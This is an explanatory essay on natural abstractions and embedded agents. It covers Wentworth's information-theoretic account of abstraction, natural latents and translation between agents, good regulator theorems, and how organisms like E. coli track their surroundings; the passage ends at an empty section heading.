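# Natural abstractions and embedded agents: how a system that lives inside another creates new abstractions by reshaping it

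## What an abstraction is and what it means to be embedded

An abstraction is a short summary of part of the world that keeps what matters for predicting other parts and drops the rest. Examples include "temperature", "tree", "species" and "money". Some abstractions seem to be useful because of the structure of the world itself, so that many different learners would arrive at them. Researchers call these natural abstractions. An embedded agent is a system that pursues goals from inside the world it models. It is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff. Together, these ideas raise the question of what happens to a world's abstractions once an agent inside it begins to act on them.

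Before there was life on Earth, an observer could have predicted most of what would happen in a pool of water from a few chemical quantities, such as its temperature, acidity and concentrations of dissolved salts. Then some of that chemistry became organisms, which responded to a few of those same quantities, multiplied where conditions suited them, and altered the water and eventually the air. A good summary of the pool now had to include which species lived in it. Much later, humans began to make metal coins. A coin's weight and alloy still predict how it will melt or corrode, but they are nearly useless for predicting who will trade a loaf of bread for it. Predicting that requires knowing the coin's denomination and having some idea of whether people trust the mint, neither of which described anything on Earth before there were people.

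### Throwing information away

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the mathematics of abstraction, defines abstraction as discarding information about a system in a way that still lets you predict some aspects of it reliably. His example is a paper street map of New York. The map leaves out potholes, water mains, building fronts and traffic lights, but you can still use it to work out how far Times Square is from the Metropolitan Museum by measuring the gap between their symbols and multiplying by the scale. The same map is useless for questions about potholes, so an abstraction is good or bad relative to some set of questions.

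An abstraction can be reliable without being exact. On a computer chip, 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a logical zero, and noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong answer. Wentworth treats the exact abstractions of pure mathematics as an unusual corner case. Species and money are among the least exact abstractions.

Measuring how much information a summary drops, and how short it is, requires three quantities. A coin toss can illustrate all three.

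The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, measured in bits: *H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)*, summed over the possible values *x*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads will usually be right.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another: *I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)*, where the last term is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Y* is known. If a friend watches a fair coin toss and always reports it correctly, the toss and the report share 1 bit. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, the toss and the report share about 0.53 bits. A report on an unrelated coin shares no information with the toss.

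Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a thing and then stops. A very short program can produce a record of a million heads in a row, because it has to encode little more than the number 1,000,000, as Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* explains for a string of a million 1s. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a description length close to a million bits.

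Description length applies to a single object, without the probability distribution that entropy and mutual information require, so it is useful for describing the one history the universe has actually had. It depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. That difference is negligible for a long record but can matter a lot for a short one.

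In these terms, a good abstraction of a system is a low-entropy variable that keeps nearly all of the system's mutual information with whatever we want to predict.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

None of this implies that two map-makers would draw the same map. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that, by and large, they would. It bundles three claims:

- The world admits short summaries. Little of the information in any one chunk of it makes a difference far away.
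- Many kinds of learner, if they have to get by in this world, find roughly the same summaries.
- Those summaries are largely the concepts that people already use.

Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the next. For example, a world might have many short summaries and different minds might use different ones, or all minds might agree on concepts that no human has.

The claim about the world has the strongest support. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle. It contains something like a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), yet six numbers specify its position and orientation, and the lid adds at most six more. He also has theorems for worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours.

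Convergence between learners is harder to establish, and in the same interview he grants that his mathematics does not yet address it. His informal argument is that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, while a learner that considered every possible way of sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples would need, by his rough count, about two to the power of a million examples. So babies must start with a strong prior sense of which groupings are worth naming. That seems right, but the argument does not show whether this sense comes from the structure of the world or from a quirk of human brains that all babies happen to share.

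Comparing learners that are less alike would help separate the two. Artificial neural networks offer one such comparison. According to *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), most results suggest that networks trained for a similar task sometimes converge on similar internal representations, though how far this goes is unclear. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that, under certain conditions, one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's, even when the agents model the same surroundings differently.

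Sceptics dispute the words "many kinds of learner". *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems with the same goals and the same freedom to explore, only one of which has an abstraction for "blue". Nobody would count this against the hypothesis, because the other system obviously lacks the right sensors. Sceptics worry that a similar example can be constructed for any abstraction, in which case agreement between learners reflects their shared equipment as much as the world. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's original post on the subject, objects that languages, cultures and even academic fields divide up the world differently, although the people in them have nearly identical brains.

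These objections seriously weaken the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which any capable learner ends up with the same concepts. But they don't refute a weaker version, in which learners with similar senses, needs and limits, living in the same surroundings, tend to settle on similar summaries. It leaves open how much of that similarity comes from the world and how much from the learners being alike. Organisms on one planet probably meet its conditions often enough for it to be useful.

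### Inside the world

Nothing so far depends on whether the map-maker is inside or outside the thing it is mapping. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how much changes when it is inside. The paper begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

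Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical theory of agents like Alexei. An AIXI agent considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the length of the environment's program in bits, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The agent itself is not computable, so it is, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, made of a more powerful sort of stuff than the environments it reasons about. This causes trouble when agents share a world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an AIXI agent whose surroundings contain a second AIXI agent. Those surroundings are no longer computable, so the true environment is not among those the first agent considers, and the agent loses the guarantees that assume it is.

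Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's other character, is part of the world she is trying to change, whereas Alexei acts on his universe and observes it from outside. She has no fixed input and output channels. She is smaller than her surroundings, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else. These features are connected. If the world is much bigger than Emmy, for instance, it may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear where her own outputs are.

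Emmy has to summarise the world because of her size. Textbook Bayesian reasoning starts from a large collection of complete hypotheses about the world and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy doesn't have room in her head for even one accurate, detailed hypothesis, so whatever she stores there has to be coarser than the world.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the point about size precise. It models a world as a computation that can run any algorithm and that follows the same local rule at every location. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of such a world and runs on the same rule. The world always has more capacity than the agent, however large the patch grows and whatever the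 agent's goal. Lewandowski and colleagues also find that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, but this result depends on the goal they give it, which is to keep its behaviour both increasingly complex and predictable from its past.

A world with enough symmetry or repetition might be an exception, because a perfectly compressed description of it might fit inside one of its own parts. Wentworth mentions this possibility but doubts that it applies to anything like the atoms in the streets of New York. Short physical laws do not obviously help either, since an agent could write them on a sheet of paper and still lack the memory and time to work out what they imply for the traffic outside.

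Wentworth claims in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. This is clearest for modelling the world, since a map that is smaller than its territory but still predicts something about it is an abstraction by definition. To choose, an agent has to work out what would happen if it acted differently, and it can only do that using its map. The map must therefore represent causes and effects, and must mark which parts of the territory are the agent's own doing. An agent that wants to improve itself also needs a map of how it makes maps. No physical barrier marks where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, and in the AXRP interview Wentworth calls that line an abstraction too.

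Wentworth offers all this as an intuition and does not try to prove it. He also sets aside some problems, such as how an agent should treat copies of itself, which he leaves for decision theory to take up later. The part most open to doubt is his plan to work out abstraction first for maps that don't affect their territory, because maps inside a territory often do affect it. If a traffic app sends every driver down the same quiet road, the road fills up and the app's prediction fails. Wentworth suggests that the app could randomise its advice among several routes. One commenter on the post replied that much of a map's value lies in its effects on the territory, and that once a theory includes these effects, beliefs may turn out to be a different kind of thing from what the simpler theory supposes.

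### From old abstractions to new ones

The traffic app is a small instance of a general process. Call the larger system, as it was before anything inside it began to change it, the original system, and call a part that carries information about the rest and acts on it a subsystem. The process then has three steps:

1. The original system has abstractions: a few high-level variables predict much of what happens in it.
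2. A subsystem takes on some of these abstractions, in the sense that its internal state comes to track them and its behaviour depends on them.
3. Its actions produce regularities that were not there before. Summaries that would have fitted nothing now fit, and these new abstractions belong to the surroundings in which the next subsystem arises.

A subsystem does not have to be an agent with goals or know what it is doing. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets the requirements of the second step because it tracks the slope of the sugar concentration and acts on it.

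*The Calculi of Emergence* (Crutchfield, 1994) describes a similar picture, a prototype universe of agents, each of which builds the most predictive model it can of its environment and then acts in ways that change that environment. Each agent's environment consists of all the other agents, so whatever one does changes what the rest have to model. Crutchfield distinguishes two senses in which a pattern can be new. Rolls of circulating fluid in a heated pan are new to the scientist who notices them, but the fluid doesn't use the pattern. Market prices, however, arise from the collective behaviour of traders, who then rely on them to decide what to make and own. Crutchfield calls this second kind intrinsic emergence, and coins are a clear example of it. *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (Flack, 2017) describes how animals in a group form their own summaries of the group and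 adjust their behaviour to them. Flack proposes to speak of a new level of organisation once nearly all members use such summaries and largely agree on them.

Two questions follow about whatever the third step produces.

One question is whether the new abstractions could have been different, or absent, under the same laws. In a passage reproduced by Farnam Street, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann points out that Henry VIII became king of England because his elder brother Arthur died, and that all the coins bearing Henry's name exist because of that accident. Those coins are highly contingent, but it is much less clear that coins in general, money, or trade are.

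The other question is whether the new abstractions are simple, meaning that they have a short description in the original system's terms. Physical laws and a starting state may be enough to generate every coin ever struck, but they do not by themselves provide a short way to tell from a list of atoms and their positions which lumps of metal are money.

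## Abstractions in a universe without life

Some abstractions are much easier than money to find in a list of atoms. If we know the positions and velocities of all the molecules in a sealed, insulated box of gas, we can use simple arithmetic to work out the number of molecules, their total energy and roughly the volume of the box. Those three numbers are enough to predict almost everything that anyone could predict about the gas an hour later. This was true of gas long before anyone existed to do the arithmetic. An abstraction can exist before anything learns it, in the sense that a short summary would predict distant or later parts of the world whether or not any system computes it.

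### Information at a distance

Those three quantities matter because nearly all the other detail disappears. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes balls that bounce around a box without losing energy. A small change in where two balls collide changes the angles at which they fly off, so a tiny error about one ball's position grows with every collision. Before long, an observer can no longer tell where any of the balls are, but their number, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. For real molecules, better instruments would not help for long, because collisions also amplify quantum uncertainty.

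Wentworth extends this idea from time to distance in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). Because physics is local, with direct effects only between neighbours, a hot toaster can affect a thermometer across the kitchen only through many layers of air. If *M₀* is the state of the toaster and *M₁*, *M₂* and so on are the states of successive layers, each layer depends on the toaster only through the layer before it, so the mutual information *I(M₀;Mₙ)* can't rise as *n* grows. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and near that limit each further layer loses almost nothing. The only information that gets far is therefore information that passes almost perfectly from layer to layer.

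Perfect transmission requires a quantity that has the same value whether you compute it from one layer or the next, so *f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁)* with probability 1. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. For example, if the layers are successive moments in a sealed box of gas, the gas's energy is such a quantity.

The constraint may hold only in the limit, so averages can carry information too. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small independent error in every cut. Any single string soon becomes a poor estimate of the original length. But the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next, and even after endless generations it is as good an estimate as one string cut to match the original directly.

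One commenter on the post found the mathematics close to a tautology. On this reading, someone who wants to predict *M₀* should keep the probabilities that *Mₙ* implies for *M₀*, and these probabilities eventually stop changing. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's research, gives a formal proof, but the theorem still provides no method for finding the conserved quantities of a given system. It also concerns only one target of prediction at a time. The commenter pointed out that someone who wants to predict many distant things might need a different summary for each.

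### A simulated example

A simulation can check whether the same summary works for several distant places. For *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), Wentworth built a network of 50,000 random variables arranged in a flat triangular mesh. Each variable is a weighted sum of the neighbours that feed into it, plus its own random noise drawn from a bell curve. He suggests picturing a solid object whose small pieces push and pull on one another while heat jostles them.

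He picked two patches of the mesh far from each other, containing 109 and 129 variables, and computed the covariance matrix between them, a 109-by-129 table in which each entry measures how one variable in the first patch varies with one in the second. Singular value decomposition splits this table into patterns. Each pattern pairs a weighted sum over one patch with a weighted sum over the other, and its singular value measures how much the two sums vary together. In a linear network like this one, the number of variables needed to summarise everything one patch reveals about the other equals the number of singular values above zero, which could have been as high as 109.

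He then repeated the calculation with the first patch and a third one elsewhere in the mesh. The largest singular values were:

| Rank | Patches 1 and 2 | Patches 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 750,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 122 | 58,800,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 251,000,000 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 2,240 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 15 |

Rounding errors make it hard to tell a very small singular value from zero. Wentworth trusts values down to about a hundred-millionth of the largest one, which leaves three for each pair of patches. Even his highest count is only seven for one pair and eight for the other. The count is better evidence than how steeply the values fall, because singular values also depend on how much the variables vary.

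In the summaries of the first patch, the two leading weighted sums were also nearly the same whichever distant patch Wentworth used for the comparison, with correlations of about 0.996. The variables on the edge of a patch would trivially have this property, since all influence has to cross them. But when he enlarged the patch, the summary stayed the same size even though the number of edge variables grew.

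The result depends partly on the layout. In a random graph where any two points are only a few steps apart, the summaries needed ten or twelve variables and matched less reliably. The strength of the connections also matters. Noise dominates when they are weak, and the whole network moves together when they are strong, so Wentworth chose a strength on the border between the two, where he expected summaries to be hardest to find. He infers, plausibly but without proof, that a network that can be summarised at the border can be summarised at any strength.

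A more serious limit is that a linear network cannot be chaotic. Wentworth hoped to handle chaotic systems by treating each small region of their behaviour as roughly linear, but he reports in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that this failed. The information that chaos erases depends on how a system's path loops back through its whole range of states, which cannot be seen from any small region. The case for gases therefore rests on conserved quantities and on the long success of statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles.

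### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell turn the idea of a summary of what distant parts share into two conditions. Statisticians use the word "latent" for a variable that a model includes but nobody observes directly. A latent Λ is natural over the parts *X₁, …, Xₙ* if it satisfies both:

- Mediation: *P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)*. Once you know Λ, the parts tell you nothing more about one another.
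- Redundancy: *H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0* for every part *i*. You can work out Λ from any one part alone.

Mediation ensures that Λ includes everything the parts share, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else. A weaker form of redundancy requires only that you can still work out Λ when any one part is missing. With two parts, the weak and strong forms are the same.

In practice both conditions hold only approximately. For two parts, mediation holds to within ε bits if the parts share at most ε bits of information once you know Λ. Redundancy holds to within ε bits if knowing either part alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ.

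Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the two types are equally likely. Let Λ be the type of coin, which is 1 bit of information, and let the parts be two batches of flips. Mediation holds exactly, because once you know the type, one batch gives no further information about the other. Redundancy depends on the size of the batches. It fails badly for single flips, since one flip leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the type, but a batch of 25 flips leaves less than 0.002 bits.

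Some choices of parts have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of three flips of a coin of unknown bias, where each flip is one part. To satisfy redundancy, a latent would have to be readable from the first flip alone, so it could hold at most one bit. But knowing the first flip does not make the other two independent, since both still depend on the bias.

A molecule of gas is like a single flip, because its speed is only weak evidence of the temperature. A cube of air one micrometre wide holds about 25 million molecules, and their average energy gives the temperature to within about 0.02%. Neighbouring cubes affect each other directly in ways that temperature does not capture, so the parts must be large enough and some distance apart. Wentworth and Lorell expect many ways of choosing such parts to give approximately the same latent.

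### Translating between two agents

Suppose that Alice and Bob have each modelled the same two parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*, with different variables inside their models. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. They assume three things:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in *X₁* and *X₂*.
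- They agree on how to divide what they observe into those two parts.
- Each agent's internal variable satisfies mediation, so it accounts for everything the two parts share.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. If it is natural, either part alone is enough to compute it, so it belongs to what the parts share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice has her guarantee and Bob uses *X₁* itself as his variable. This satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be computable from *X₁* alone. By the same argument, it must also be computable from *X₂* alone, which completes the redundancy condition.

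The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob has memorised the state of every molecule in one chunk of gas, he can calculate the temperature Alice uses to describe the gas, but she can't calculate the molecules' states from the temperature. When both variables are natural, each determines the other. For example, if Alice describes a gas by its temperature and pressure and Bob describes it by its pressure and density, either can use the ideal gas law to calculate the other's numbers.

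The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often. Seeing a second batch of 1,000 flips would leave her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave her with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

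It does not tolerate small differences in the agents' predictions nearly as well. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), also by Wentworth and Lorell, describes a channel with a million random bits of input and a million bits of output. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being right, about one in 10¹⁵, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either one's mind. But the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message and the second agent's is empty, even though both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

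Some commenters replied that concepts ought to work this way, since a short paper describing a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up the brain. This seems to defend the example well, because the two agents disagree about the only property of the channel that matters, and 50 bits is small only compared with a million. But the defence doesn't restore the theorem for agents who nearly agree. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a bound for one specially constructed latent, though the bound weakens as the number of parts grows.

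Another gap concerns latents that contain some randomness of their own, so the parts do not fully determine them. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever such a latent approximately satisfies the conditions, one without the extra randomness does too. They then found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question is still open.

### Stars, orbits, crystals and elements

One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends, with some randomness, only on its present state. Suppose that over *T* steps, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The lasting component is then approximately a natural latent between the initial state and the state *T* steps later.

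A gas molecule in one of two chambers joined by a pinhole might have a one-in-a-million chance of passing through in any second. After a minute, it could be anywhere in its chamber but has almost certainly not left. Knowing its starting chamber leaves only about 0.001 bits of uncertainty about which chamber it ends in, so "which chamber" is a good summary over a minute. Over a year, the molecule passes through about 30 times, and its starting chamber no longer helps predict where it is.

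Planetary orbits have a similar separation of timescales. Six numbers specify a planet's position and motion around its star at a given moment. Five of them describe the size, shape and orientation of the orbit, and would never change if the planet and star were alone. The sixth gives the planet's place along the orbit, which changes all the time. The pull of other planets makes the solar system chaotic over millions of years, so nobody can calculate where along its orbit the Earth will be 100 million years from now, but the orbit will almost certainly be about the same size as it is today.

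Most details of a star's structure have little effect far away. The Sun contains roughly 10⁵⁷ protons and neutrons, yet the Earth's orbit depends almost entirely on the Sun's total mass and the position of its centre. The extra pull from a bulge on a star weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the main pull weakens with the square. At ten times the distance, the main pull is 100 times weaker and the bulge's is 10,000 times weaker. Sunlight also loses detail, because matter repeatedly absorbs and re-emits the energy released in the Sun's core during the tens of thousands of years or more it takes to reach the surface. The light that escapes carries information about the surface's temperature and composition, and practically none about which nuclei fused.

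In a crystal, the same arrangement of atoms repeats throughout. A grain of table salt contains about 10¹⁸ ions, but anyone who knows the repeating unit, and the position and orientation of one small piece, can say roughly where the ions are at the other end of the grain. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about a chair, whose position and orientation are natural over its parts at one time and whose shape is natural over time. Both examples are approximate. Sound waves make distant parts of a crystal vibrate together, and real crystals have cracks and impurities that can't be predicted from the repeating unit.

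Wentworth and Lorell use two natural latents to describe kinds of things. Their example is dogs, but chemical elements fit the account better. The first latent is the kind an object belongs to, which is a natural latent over the object's properties. You can identify gold from its spectrum, density or melting point, and once you know it is gold, measuring one of these tells you little more about the others. The second is the general properties of the kind, which are a natural latent over large groups of its members, so two chemists can study different samples and reach the same conclusions about gold.

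This sounds circular, because the members define the properties and the properties pick out the members. Wentworth answers that two equations in two unknowns are circular in the same way and usually have only a few solutions. A commenter objected that someone still has to choose which properties to compare, and Wentworth replied that good kinds barely depend on that choice. This is convincing for elements, because an atom can have 79 protons or 80 but nothing in between, and that difference affects nearly all of its chemistry. It's less convincing for kinds with less distinct boundaries. Even sorting atoms by element leaves something out, because atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons. That difference matters little in most chemical reactions but a great deal in a nuclear reactor.

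### What physics contributes

Locality, conservation laws and the separation of scales seem to explain most of the abstractions in these examples. Because of locality, distant things affect each other only through many intermediate steps, where noise and chaos can destroy detail. Conservation laws preserve a few quantities through those steps. Separation of scales makes other quantities conserved in practice. Chemical reactions typically involve a few electronvolts of energy per atom, while changing a nucleus usually involves millions, so fires and volcanoes rearrange atoms without turning one element into another.

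Locality alone would probably produce a different set of abstractions. Conway's Game of Life has a local rule but conserves nothing like energy, and a moving pattern can hit another and disappear, leaving nothing behind. It still has recognisable objects, but the state of one region is a less reliable guide to what happened in another.

Critics doubt that physics determines the abstractions even for a gas. Their main argument concerns coarse-graining, which means treating many detailed states as one. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists count the microscopic states that fit its energy and volume. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists must first divide the possible states into cells, and nothing in classical physics determines the size of the cells. Under the exact classical laws, the entropy of the detailed probability distribution never changes. Only the entropy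 calculated after someone has chosen how to group the states can rise. If different choices led to different abstractions, the abstractions would depend partly on who chose.

Changing the size of the cells adds the same constant to the entropy of every state. Predictions use only the differences in entropy between states, so they stay the same. Quantum mechanics also gives a natural cell size through Planck's constant.

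The choice of which states to group together matters more, but the behaviour of the gas limits the useful options. Someone could classify gases by whether the fifth decimal digit of each molecule's speed is odd or even, but collisions would make that classification useless almost immediately. Once an observer knows the conserved quantities, such as energy, no other single quantity would halve the remaining uncertainty, and learning much more would require tracking every molecule.

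Even given these replies, someone has to decide which parts of the world to relate, over what period and how precisely, and those decisions depend on the observer's senses and goals. Wentworth's slides for a talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, similarly describe people picking chunks of the world that have small summaries. In the two-chamber example, "which chamber" is a good summary over a minute but useless over a year. Both are facts about the gas, and the choice of period determines which one is relevant.

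Another objection is that a single abstraction may have no single physical basis. The temperature of a gas reflects the motion of its molecules, but radiation in empty space has a temperature too. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) starts from a similar puzzle about what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. It proves that a variable that is natural over a mixture of situations, and stays natural when the proportions change, is approximately natural in each situation separately. This may help explain how one concept can cover physically different cases, but the post leaves that application for later.

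The abstractions that fit a lifeless universe also change over time. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a simplified magnet, a grid of tiny magnets that each tend to align with their neighbours. Distant regions share no information to summarise when this tendency is weak, but when it is strong enough, most of the grid points the same way and that shared direction becomes a natural latent. They treat a change in the set of natural latents as the defining feature of a phase change. Freezing is another example, because a block of ice has a lasting shape and orientation that liquid water lacks.

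Similar changes happened throughout the early universe. For its first few hundred thousand years, it was too hot for stable atoms. Almost all the atoms that then formed were hydrogen and helium, so a chemist's description of carbon would have fitted practically nothing until stars began to make carbon. New summaries can therefore start to fit the world before any subsystem has tracked the old ones or acted on them.

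## How a subsystem comes to carry the abstractions of its surroundings

A rock in the sun warms and cools with the air, so its internal state tracks the air's temperature. But nothing the rock does depends on that state, so it does not carry the abstraction "temperature" the way an organism can.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* tracks its surroundings and acts on what it detects, using very little machinery. It swims in roughly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a new, nearly random direction. Receptors on its surface bind certain sugars and amino acids. A slower process adds or removes chemical tags on these receptors until their signal returns to its usual level, so the tags record the concentration of the substance a few seconds ago. If the concentration is higher now, the bacterium tumbles less often. Runs towards higher concentrations therefore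 last longer than runs away from them, and the bacterium drifts towards higher concentrations even though it cannot steer.

Like the temperature of a gas, the concentration of sugar was a good abstraction before anything tracked it. At one micromole per litre, a cubic micrometre of water contains about 600 sugar molecules, a number that changes slowly and is nearly the same in neighbouring bits of water. The bacterium tracks little more than whether the concentration is rising.

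### Selection and learning

Bacteria inherit the tendency to follow sugar rather than learning it individually. Mutations produced variants whose swimming depended on different chemicals, and the variants that responded to useful chemicals left more descendants. Selection thus stored information in the genome about which variables to track, while the tags on the receptors track the present values of those variables.

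Learning can do the first of these jobs within one lifetime. A dog, for example, can learn to come running at the sound of a tin opener. Artificial neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly and slightly adjusts the strengths of a network's connections to reduce its errors. Learning is much faster than selection and stores its results in a brain or network instead of a genome.

Both processes keep what has worked, regardless of why it worked. *E. coli* also swims towards fucose, a sugar it can't use, because fucose binds to the same receptor as a sugar it can use. This mistake presumably did its ancestors little harm in most of the places where they lived.

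Selection and learning reward success, and knowledge matters to them only if success requires it. Several theorems address when it does.

### What a good regulator has to know

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator, such as a thermostat, responds to the state *S* of a system with an output *R*, and *S* and *R* together determine an outcome *Z*. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the entropy of *Z* as low as possible. They assume that the regulator has perfect information about *S*.

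Suppose that, for some state of the system, the regulator's output varies, sometimes producing one outcome and sometimes another. The regulator could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the output that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state of the system, and any randomness left in its output doesn't affect the outcome. Removing that randomness makes the output a function of the system's state, which is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

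This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. A regulator that gives the same output in every state also counts as a model, because a constant is a function. Regulators are judged only by how low they keep the entropy of the outcome, so a thermostat that keeps a greenhouse at a steady 60 °C scores as well as one that keeps it at 20 °C. And a regulator that already has perfect information about the system has nothing to infer, whereas a bacterium has to infer the slope of the sugar concentration from the molecules that happen to hit it.

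Wentworth's repaired version makes the regulator remember something. It first receives data *X* about the system and stores a summary *M*. It then receives further information *Y*, which can change the task it faces, and it chooses an action using only *M* and *Y*. The theorem has three conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- *M* contains no more information than those decisions require.
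- The tasks are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the state of the system, at least one task calls for different actions.

The memory *M* therefore has the same value for two sets of data exactly when they imply the same probabilities for the system's state. It keeps all the information in the data that affects those probabilities and discards the rest.

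For example, suppose you look at the sky in the morning and have to make plans later without looking again. Two patterns of cloud each mean a 20% chance of rain, and a third means 5%. If you only ever have to decide whether to hang out the washing, which is worth doing if the chance is below 30%, you can treat all three patterns alike. If someone might also suggest a picnic, which is worth having only if the chance is below 10%, you must remember whether you saw the third pattern. With enough possible plans, you have to remember the exact chance of rain, but you can still forget the shapes of the clouds.

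The conclusion depends mostly on the condition about varied tasks, which *E. coli* hardly meets. As it swims, it mainly decides whether to tumble, so it can do well with a memory that distinguishes very few cases. The other two conditions are also idealised, since selection and learning rarely produce perfect decisions or the smallest possible memory.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop these conditions. They assume only that an agent and its environment, if they start in a suitable state, stay within some set of good states. They prove that, in deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, an observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs that the agent updates consistently as new sensor readings arrive.

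A thermostat might switch its heater on when a room cools to 19 °C and off when the room reaches 21 °C. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is no warmer than 21 °C, because the heater is on only when that is true. In general, the belief attached to an internal state is the set of environmental states that can occur with it while regulation is working.

Because the theorem is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also stress that the observer chooses where the agent ends and what its goal is. Their theorem is therefore a poor test of whether something carries an abstraction, since even a doorstop passes. A better guide is how much the internal state changes with the surroundings,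 and by that standard *E. coli* falls between the doorstop and the detective.

### When different goals favour the same summary

Two agents that both need to remember something may need to remember different things. *Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 post distinct from the review *Natural Abstractions*, examines when agents with different goals prefer the same summary. In its model, an agent observes the state of the world, compresses it into one of a limited number of signals, and chooses an action using only that signal.

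Without further assumptions, agents agree on very little about how best to summarize the world. A theorem named after the statistician David Blackwell implies that one summary is at least as good as another for every possible goal only if the second can be produced from the first by discarding or scrambling information. If two summaries sort the world into the same number of groups in different ways, each is better than the other for some goal.

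Agents agree more when they share a world in which actions have the same effects for everyone and goals concern only the outcomes. One of the post's examples amounts to a game in which a machine displays one of four colours and plays one of five notes, chosen independently. The agent may then name any prize, along with either the colour or the note. It always wins the prize if it names the right note, wins 99% of the time if it names the right colour, and otherwise gets nothing.

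An agent with four possible memories should remember the colour, which wins 99% of the time. Using those four memories for the five notes would win only 80% of the time. An agent with five possible memories should remember the note, which wins every time. This holds whatever prize the agent wants. But the colour and the note share no information, so a small increase in capacity can replace one natural summary with an unrelated one.

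In another of the post's examples, all agents agree on how to sort the world into four groups or 14, but disagree for the numbers in between. The best five-group summaries all keep the four-way division and add detail to it. This is closer to what the natural abstraction hypothesis requires, because small and large agents would share a core of concepts.

The post also qualifies Wentworth's repaired theorem. The memory *M* has to separate the right cases, but it need not contain the probabilities, because they can be built into how the agent uses the memory. In the weather example, you might remember only "type 3 sky" and have a fixed habit of accepting picnics on such days. Similarly, *E. coli*'s receptor tags record a recent concentration, and its inherited chemistry determines how it responds.

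These results show that agreement depends on the environment, but they don't establish that our environment is the kind that produces it. The post treats the world as a list of states with no distances between them, ignores how much computation agents need, and assumes that they make perfect use of their summaries. The model also doesn't yet include the locality of physics, which explains many abstractions in a lifeless universe.

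### Agents that cope with change

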